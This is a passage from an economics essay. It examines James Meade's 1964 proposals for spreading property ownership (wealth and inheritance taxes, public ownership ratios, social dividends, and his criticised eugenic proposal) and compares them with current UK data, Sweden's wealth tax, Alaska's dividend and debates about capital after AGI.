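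Reliefs narrow the tax further. The law disregards 90 per cent of the value of qualifying farms and family businesses, and some people can inherit a home tax-free. Gifts of up to €3,000 a year from each giver don't count towards the total, so two parents can pass €120,000 to each child over twenty years without using any of the allowance. The October 2026 budget raised all three allowances but made no wider reforms (The Irish Times, *All inheritance tax-free thresholds rise in the budget but no wider reforms*, 2026).

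### Helping people with little property

Meade thought that helping small owners to accumulate property was at least as important as taxing large ones. He wanted investment funds to pool small savings so that people of modest means could hold riskier assets with higher returns. This would raise V, the rate of return in his growth formula, for small properties. He also favoured giving employees shares in their firms and letting council tenants buy their homes by instalments.

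Investment funds suit Meade's purpose best because they spread risk across many firms. Employees who hold shares in their own firm can lose their savings and their jobs at the same time. Home ownership gives people security, but Trammell and Patel point out that an ordinary house is unlikely to benefit much from automation because it isn't used to make robots or computers. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Even investment funds may miss some of the best returns if fast-growing firms stay private. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest encouraging firms to sell shares to the public and letting banks invest savers' deposits more freely.

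These measures do little for people who have nothing left over to save. Governments can instead give everyone some capital to start with. In the United States, a July 2025 law created investment accounts for children, called Trump Accounts. The Treasury contributes $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and children generally can't withdraw it before they turn 18.

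If the funds return 7 per cent a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 by age 18. A child whose family also adds the full $5,000 every year would have about $173,000. The grant gives property to children who would otherwise have none, but the accounts also help families who can already save a great deal. A scheme closer to Meade's aims would make the grant larger and pay for it by taxing large inheritances.

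### Education

Education also affects ownership by changing what people can earn and save. Meade thought free elementary schooling had reduced inequality, but he was less confident about universities. Expanding them would leave fewer unskilled workers competing for jobs, which should raise unskilled wages. But students give up several years of earnings, which poorer families find harder to afford.

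His larger worry was selection by ability. A fair system would give a poor child the same chances as an equally able rich one, but it would also send the most able people into the best-paid work, where they could accumulate the most property. Ability, earnings and wealth would become more closely linked, and ownership could become more unequal than before. Meade cited the British sociologist Michael Young's *The Rise of the Meritocracy* on this point.

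Governments might then have to choose between spending money where it raised output most and spending it where it equalised earnings most. Smaller primary-school classes might achieve both aims. But Meade thought automation might make it more productive to train a few technicians very thoroughly than to improve everyone's education. He said he didn't know whether the two aims would conflict, and warned economists against comfortably assuming, without research, that they wouldn't.

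### Meade's eugenic proposal

Meade described himself as "a radical in politics, but a believer in Eugenics", the idea of improving a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. He expected that as opportunities became fairer, differences in earnings would increasingly reflect innate ability. He therefore wanted low earners to have fewer children relative to high earners. Public health services would make contraception available to everyone, with particular attention to what he called "problem families". To encourage high earners to have children, the government would tax those without children more heavily relative to parents and stop means-testing student grants.

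Meade said he wouldn't recommend larger families for the rich and smaller ones for the poor merely to equalise property, but he welcomed that effect. Rich parents would divide their fortunes among more children, and poor parents would divide their small properties among fewer. He ruled out compulsion and said that earning power was only one desirable quality among many.

The main objection is that the state would treat low earners as people who ought to have fewer children. Making contraception available lets people choose the family they want, but Meade also wanted their choices to change the population in a particular direction. His proposal also relied on earnings as a sign of innate ability, although much of his book explains how inheritance, schooling and luck shape what people earn and own. He thought fairer conditions would weaken this criticism, but he proposed the contraception campaign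 for Britain in 1964, where those conditions did not exist.

Elsewhere in the book, Meade used figures from the British psychologist Cyril Burt to illustrate how intelligence might pass from parents to children. In these figures, the children of parents in the highest and lowest occupations scored closer to the average than their parents did. In a note added in 1992, Meade acknowledged that Burt had been severely criticised for the "slipshod and unprofessional way" in which he had collected and presented the figures. Meade still thought that children's scores would almost certainly move towards the average in so far as intelligence was inherited. If so, the children of high and low earners would differ less in inherited ability than their parents do, which weakens the case for trying to influence who has children.

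## Public ownership, the social dividend and Meade's case for a mixture

Meade introduced the socialist state by imagining that another magic wand had transferred all property to it. Employers still pay the efficient wage, however low it is. Rent, interest and profits go to the state, which uses them to pay every citizen an equal social dividend.

Suppose the hundred workers who produce £100,000 a week and earn £200 each are the whole population. The state receives the other £80,000 and pays everyone an £800 dividend, so each person has £1,000. If automation then halved the wage to £100 without changing output, the dividend would rise to £900 and everyone would still have £1,000.

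Equal private ownership would produce the same incomes, but Meade thought public ownership made it easier to save enough. A society without rich people loses its biggest savers, so the government may have to save instead. Suppose the hundred citizens need to invest £10,000 a week but choose to save only £4,000. If they own the property themselves, the government must raise the other £6,000 in taxes, which may discourage work. If the state owns the property, it can cut each citizen's dividend from £800 to £740, and workers still keep every extra pound they earn.

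### Managing property and owning it

A state can own property without running any firms, and it can run firms without being any richer. If a government buys a coal company for £100 million and pays with £100 million of new bonds, it manages more property, but it owes the former owners as much as the company is worth. Meade therefore used two measures. The fraction of real property that the state manages is Ks/K, where K is the value of all the land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods in the country and Ks is the part in public hands. The net public ownership ratio also subtracts the public debt, D:

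(Ks − D)/K

In Meade's figures, the British state managed 42 per cent of the country's real property, but its net ownership was minus 14 per cent. Private citizens owned £57,000 million of property, including government debt, while the country's real property was worth only £50,000 million. Meade concluded that Britain was semi-socialist in its management and "anti-Socialist" in its ownership.

| | Meade's figures, 1964 | Latest figures |
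|---|---|---|
| All real property (K) | £50 billion | £13,500 billion |
| Publicly managed property (Ks) | £21 billion | £1,898 billion |
| Public debt (D) | £28 billion | £3,058 billion |
| Share managed by the state (Ks/K) | 42% | 14% |
| Net public ownership ratio | −14% | −9% |

The latest figures for public assets and debt are for the end of October 2026 and come from ONS (2026). The figure for all property is for the end of 2025 and comes from ONS's *The national balance sheet and capital stocks, preliminary estimates, UK* (2026). The definitions have changed a little. K now includes software and research, which Meade did not list, and D now includes debt owed to foreigners and subtracts cash and other liquid assets. A broader measure, which also counts the government's less liquid financial assets and its other liabilities, gives a ratio of about minus 6 per cent.

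The state now manages a far smaller fraction of the country's property than in 1964, yet its net ownership is slightly less negative. Privatisation helps to explain this, because a government that sells a company at a fair price and repays debt with the money stops managing it without becoming poorer.

In a footnote, Meade described the opposite of the Britain he knew. Private firms could manage practically all property while the state owned most of the wealth, either by lending to the firms or by financing investment trusts that held their shares. Ks would then be close to zero and D would be large and negative, because the public would owe money to the state.

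The ratio is a rough guide to how large a dividend the state could pay. Ks includes roads, schools and hospitals, most of which earn no money, so a state could have a positive ratio and still have nothing to distribute.

### Why Meade wanted both kinds of ownership

A higher ratio gives the state more income from its assets or a smaller interest bill, so it can cut taxes or pay larger benefits. The ONS estimates that interest cost the British central government £71.9 billion in the seven months to October 2026. If the state owned more, private owners would receive less interest and profit, but lower taxes or higher benefits would make up for it. Meade also expected people to save more, because they would have the same incomes as before but less property to fall back on.

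Meade thought a person with £1,000 a year and £10,000 of property was better off than one with £1,000 a year and no property, because property brings security and independence. This counted against having the state own everything, which the case for public ownership would otherwise support.

He then showed why the state couldn't create that security just by issuing debt. If it gave every citizen £1,000,000 of new public debt and raised each person's taxes to cover the interest, everyone would be a millionaire with the same net income as before. At 4 per cent interest, someone who earned £1,000 a year would also receive £40,000 in interest and owe £40,000 more in tax. The tax rate would have to be about 98 per cent, so they would keep only about £2 of an extra £100 in earnings. Meade put the rate at 99.9 per cent and expected everyone to stop work and try to live on their capital, until "economic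 life would grind to a standstill".

So private property means higher taxes but gives its owners security. Each further increase in private property does more harm through taxes and adds less security. Raising a tax rate from 20 to 30 per cent cuts what a worker keeps from an extra pound by an eighth, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent cuts it by half. A first £10,000 of savings may let someone leave a bad job, but another £10,000 makes less difference to a person who already has £500,000. The best point therefore lies somewhere between wholly private and wholly public ownership. Meade said "I cannot tell you where it is" and doubted that he could define it rigorously. He had only a hunch that Britain's ratio of public to private property should be much higher.

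The benefit of private property also depends on who holds it. If a few people own nearly all of it, the country pays for their security through higher taxes, while most citizens get no such security. Meade therefore wanted to increase public ownership and spread the remaining private property at the same time.

### A single levy or a yearly surplus

The quickest way to raise the ratio would be a capital levy, a one-off tax that transferred part of everyone's property to the state. Meade thought this would be self-defeating, because people will go on saving only if they believe the government won't repeat the levy. A levy of 5 per cent would still leave the state owning little, so owners would reasonably expect another. A levy of 50 per cent might persuade them that the state had taken enough, but valuing and transferring half the country's property at once would be enormously difficult, administratively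 and politically.

Meade preferred the government to run a budget surplus every year and use it to repay debt or buy income-earning assets. The money would come from an annual wealth tax, charged on the total value of what a person owns, at rates that rise with that value.

Meade thought this wealth tax would discourage risk-taking less than a tax on property income. Suppose one person has £100,000 in safe bonds that yield 2 per cent and another has £100,000 in new businesses that yield 10 per cent on average. A 50 per cent tax on property income takes £1,000 from the first and £5,000 from the second. A 3 per cent wealth tax raises the same total but takes £3,000 from each. Before tax, the riskier investment earns £8,000 more a year. The income tax cuts that difference to £4,000, while the wealth tax leaves it unchanged.

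The advantage is smaller when ventures fail. In a year without profits, the owner would owe no tax on property income but would still owe a wealth tax, and might have to sell part of the business to pay it. Meade claimed only that the wealth tax would probably do less harm to enterprise, and he acknowledged the extra work of valuing everyone's property.

Meade accepted that the tax would reduce private saving. If owners paid £100 in tax and saved £100 less, the government could save the £100 instead, and total saving would not change. But the tax also makes saving less rewarding, so owners might save £150 less. The country would then save £50 less overall, a possibility Meade's argument doesn't cover.

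He also did not want the surplus to cause unemployment. Rich people would pay much of a wealth tax out of past savings, so the tax would reduce spending only slightly. The government could offset that reduction with easier credit or a small cut in taxes on income.

### The six-point programme and the risk of emigration

Meade ended the book with six measures for Britain:

1. a lifetime receipts tax in place of the existing death duties;
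2. the same tax on gifts made during life;
3. a large budget surplus, paid for by an annual wealth tax;
4. help for people with little property to build up more;
5. schooling that equalised the chances of equally able children;
6. his eugenic proposal on family size.

He warned that one country acting alone might lose able and enterprising people to countries that taxed large fortunes less. Nobody could say in advance how many would leave, but he expected that some countries would have to reform more slowly because of this risk. He hoped liberal countries would reform at broadly the same pace, since otherwise governments might resort to illiberal controls on the movement of people and money. To address this, he suggested in 1991 that the European Community levy its own tax and pay every citizen a modest basic income, which national governments could top up (Citizen's Income Trust's *On Citizen’s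 Income and related topics* reprints the passage).

Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Taxing Top Wealth* how many wealthy people leave a country because of a wealth tax. They used official records from Sweden, which abolished its wealth tax in 2007, to compare households rich enough to have paid the tax with slightly less wealthy households that had not. The repeal made the wealthy about 30 per cent less likely to leave, but few of them left in any year, so the effect on their number was small. A rise of one percentage point in the top wealth tax rate would eventually reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. Two earlier reforms in Denmark produced similar estimates.

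When a business owner liable for the tax moved abroad, employment in their firms fell by a third. But other Swedish firms acquired 45 per cent of those that closed, and most employees suffered little lasting loss. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that emigration caused by the extra percentage point of tax would reduce employment across the whole economy by 0.02 per cent and output by 0.10 per cent.

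For each extra dollar that the tax would otherwise raise, the government loses about 22 cents to emigration and another 54 cents because owners who stay save less, avoid tax or evade it. Meade's surplus would therefore be much smaller than you would expect from the tax rate.

Norway's recent experience looks worse. Blandhol (2025), in *Curbing Tax Flight*, found that when Norway raised its wealth tax on the richest, the share of affected households leaving the country rose from 0.2 per cent a year to more than 2 per cent in the year of the reform. Some may only have brought forward a move they were already planning, so the one-year figure can exaggerate the lasting effect. But it shows that the Swedish estimate can't be applied everywhere. The Swedish tax was also mild for business owners, because it exempted private firms in which they held more than a quarter of the shares. A tax that covered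 those firms, as Meade's would, might drive more owners abroad.

### Sweden abandons the model

Sweden has since abolished the taxes on wealth, gifts and inheritances that Meade held up as a model in 1964. The gift and inheritance tax ended on 1 January 2005, according to the Cato Institute's *The Impact of Abolishing the Gift and Inheritance Tax on Swedish Firms*. The wealth tax, which dated from 1911, ended in 2007. A centre-right government had voted to end it from 1995, but the Social Democrats won power and cancelled the repeal before it took effect.

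Avoidance did much to discredit Sweden's inheritance tax. Henrekson and Waldenström (2016), in *Inheritance Taxation in Sweden, 1885–2004*, describe how a series of tax cuts for family firms in the 1970s gave rich families more ways to avoid the tax, while middle-class heirs faced rising rates.

The wealth tax developed a similar problem. *The Rise and Fall of Swedish Wealth Taxation* (Henrekson and Du Rietz, 2014) records that from 1978 Sweden valued firms not listed on the stock exchange at only 30 per cent of their book value, and that in 1991 it exempted them from the wealth tax altogether. By 1999 the tax reached the richest 8 per cent of households, so a couple with a valuable house and some savings could owe it even though a factory owner owed nothing on the factory.

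Opponents also blamed the tax for driving out entrepreneurs. Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth Taxation and Migration Patterns of the Wealthy*, quote the Liberal leader Bengt Westerberg, who complained that the owners of IKEA, Tetra Pak and H&M had all moved abroad. Their later estimates suggest that the tax did increase such departures, but that these did little harm to the economy as a whole.

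By 2006 Sweden's wealth tax raised only 0.16 per cent of GDP, and it had never raised more than 0.4 per cent since the war. In Britain today, 0.16 per cent of GDP is about £5 billion a year. A surplus of that size would take more than two centuries just to bring Britain's net public ownership up to zero, and in the year to March 2026 the public sector instead ran a deficit of £47.4 billion on day-to-day spending. Meade's plan needs a wealth tax with few exemptions, and Sweden found exemptions politically hard to resist.

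### Topsy-turvy nationalisation

Meade had wanted a social dividend long before 1964. Van Trier's *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'* traces Meade's use of the term to a paper he wrote for the Labour Party in 1935, in which the profits of state-owned industries would fund the dividend. By the 1980s he wanted the state to own shares across the economy and leave private managers to compete. He called this "topsy-turvy nationalisation" because it reversed the usual practice, in which governments took over the management of an industry and then owed its former owners compensation.

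Meade still wanted to avoid the high tax rates of a welfare state. In a 1989 article that the Citizen's Income Trust reprints, he estimated that paying everyone an adequate basic income out of taxes might mean raising the basic rate of income tax from 25 to 80 per cent. A state that had repaid its debts and built up a "National Asset" could pay for much of this basic income from its investment income.

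According to *Citizen ownership*, an openDemocracy essay by the political theorist Stuart White, the community would ideally own about half of all national assets. If half of Britain's real property earned 3 per cent a year after costs, it would yield about £200 billion, or roughly £2,900 for each person. That would be a useful supplement to wages but not enough to live on. If automation raised the return on property, the dividend would grow.

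In 1985 a working group of the Social Democratic Party (SDP), a centrist party that Meade advised, proposed a way to build up such a fund without collecting any cash. Each year, companies would give the fund new shares equal to, for example, 1.5 per cent of those already issued. At that rate, the fund would own about 14 per cent of each company after ten years and half after 47. For existing shareholders, this would work much like an annual wealth tax of 1.5 per cent, except that they would pay it through a shrinking share of the company. The scheme would not cover houses or land, which make up much of the country's property.

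The SDP adopted the fund as party policy in 1986, although its leaders opposed the idea as "statist". White believes no other British party had ever done so. The SDP merged with the Liberals after the 1987 election. In 1989 the new party's leader, Paddy Ashdown, backed a smaller version of the fund, which would hold a tenth of the assets of large firms.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska comes closest to what Meade had in mind. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a permanent fund, which holds shares and other assets around the world. Each year the state pays residents an equal dividend, which was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025.

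The Alaskan fund shows that a government can own a large portfolio, leave firms to their managers and pay everyone the same amount without a means test. Because the fund started with oil money, it offers little evidence about whether a country could build one by taxing wealth. The dividend has also been insecure. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the yearly budget. A family that owned its shares directly would not have had to rely on the governor for its income from them.

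### Who should control the capital

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) take up this question for a future in which AI and robots can do people's work. They compare ways of sharing the gains by how much control over capital each gives citizens. A basic income gives them the least, because they can influence firms only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate those firms. With a public fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends if a firm moves abroad, which partly answers Meade's worry about emigration. Universal basic capital gives citizens the most control, because they hold the shares and votes themselves.

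Control matters because people whose work nobody needs can't threaten to strike. Some economists and political thinkers fear that governments and owners would then gradually stop supporting them. As an extreme substitute for a strike, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machines with a switch to turn them off. But they think the fear may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

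They give several reasons why the state might provide capital instead of giving people cash to buy their own. People may save too little, and concentrated ownership may threaten everyone else's political freedom. Large investors may also get better returns, which favours a single public fund over millions of small accounts.

The main objection to such a fund is that it would concentrate power in the government. Ministers who controlled half the shares in every large company could appoint their allies as directors, protect failing firms in marginal constituencies or raise the dividend just before an election. Citizens who relied on the dividend might hesitate to oppose them. Meade argued that private property lets people stand up to those who provide their income, and this argument applies just as strongly when the provider is the state.

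Meade's mixture reduces this danger, because citizens would also have property of their own and private managers would still run the firms. A government could go further and hold shares without votes. But if the state held half of a company's shares and could not vote, a private investor could control the company with just over a quarter of all its shares. This would make it easier for a few rich owners to control the economy, unless the government had also spread the private shares widely or given the fund's votes to citizens.
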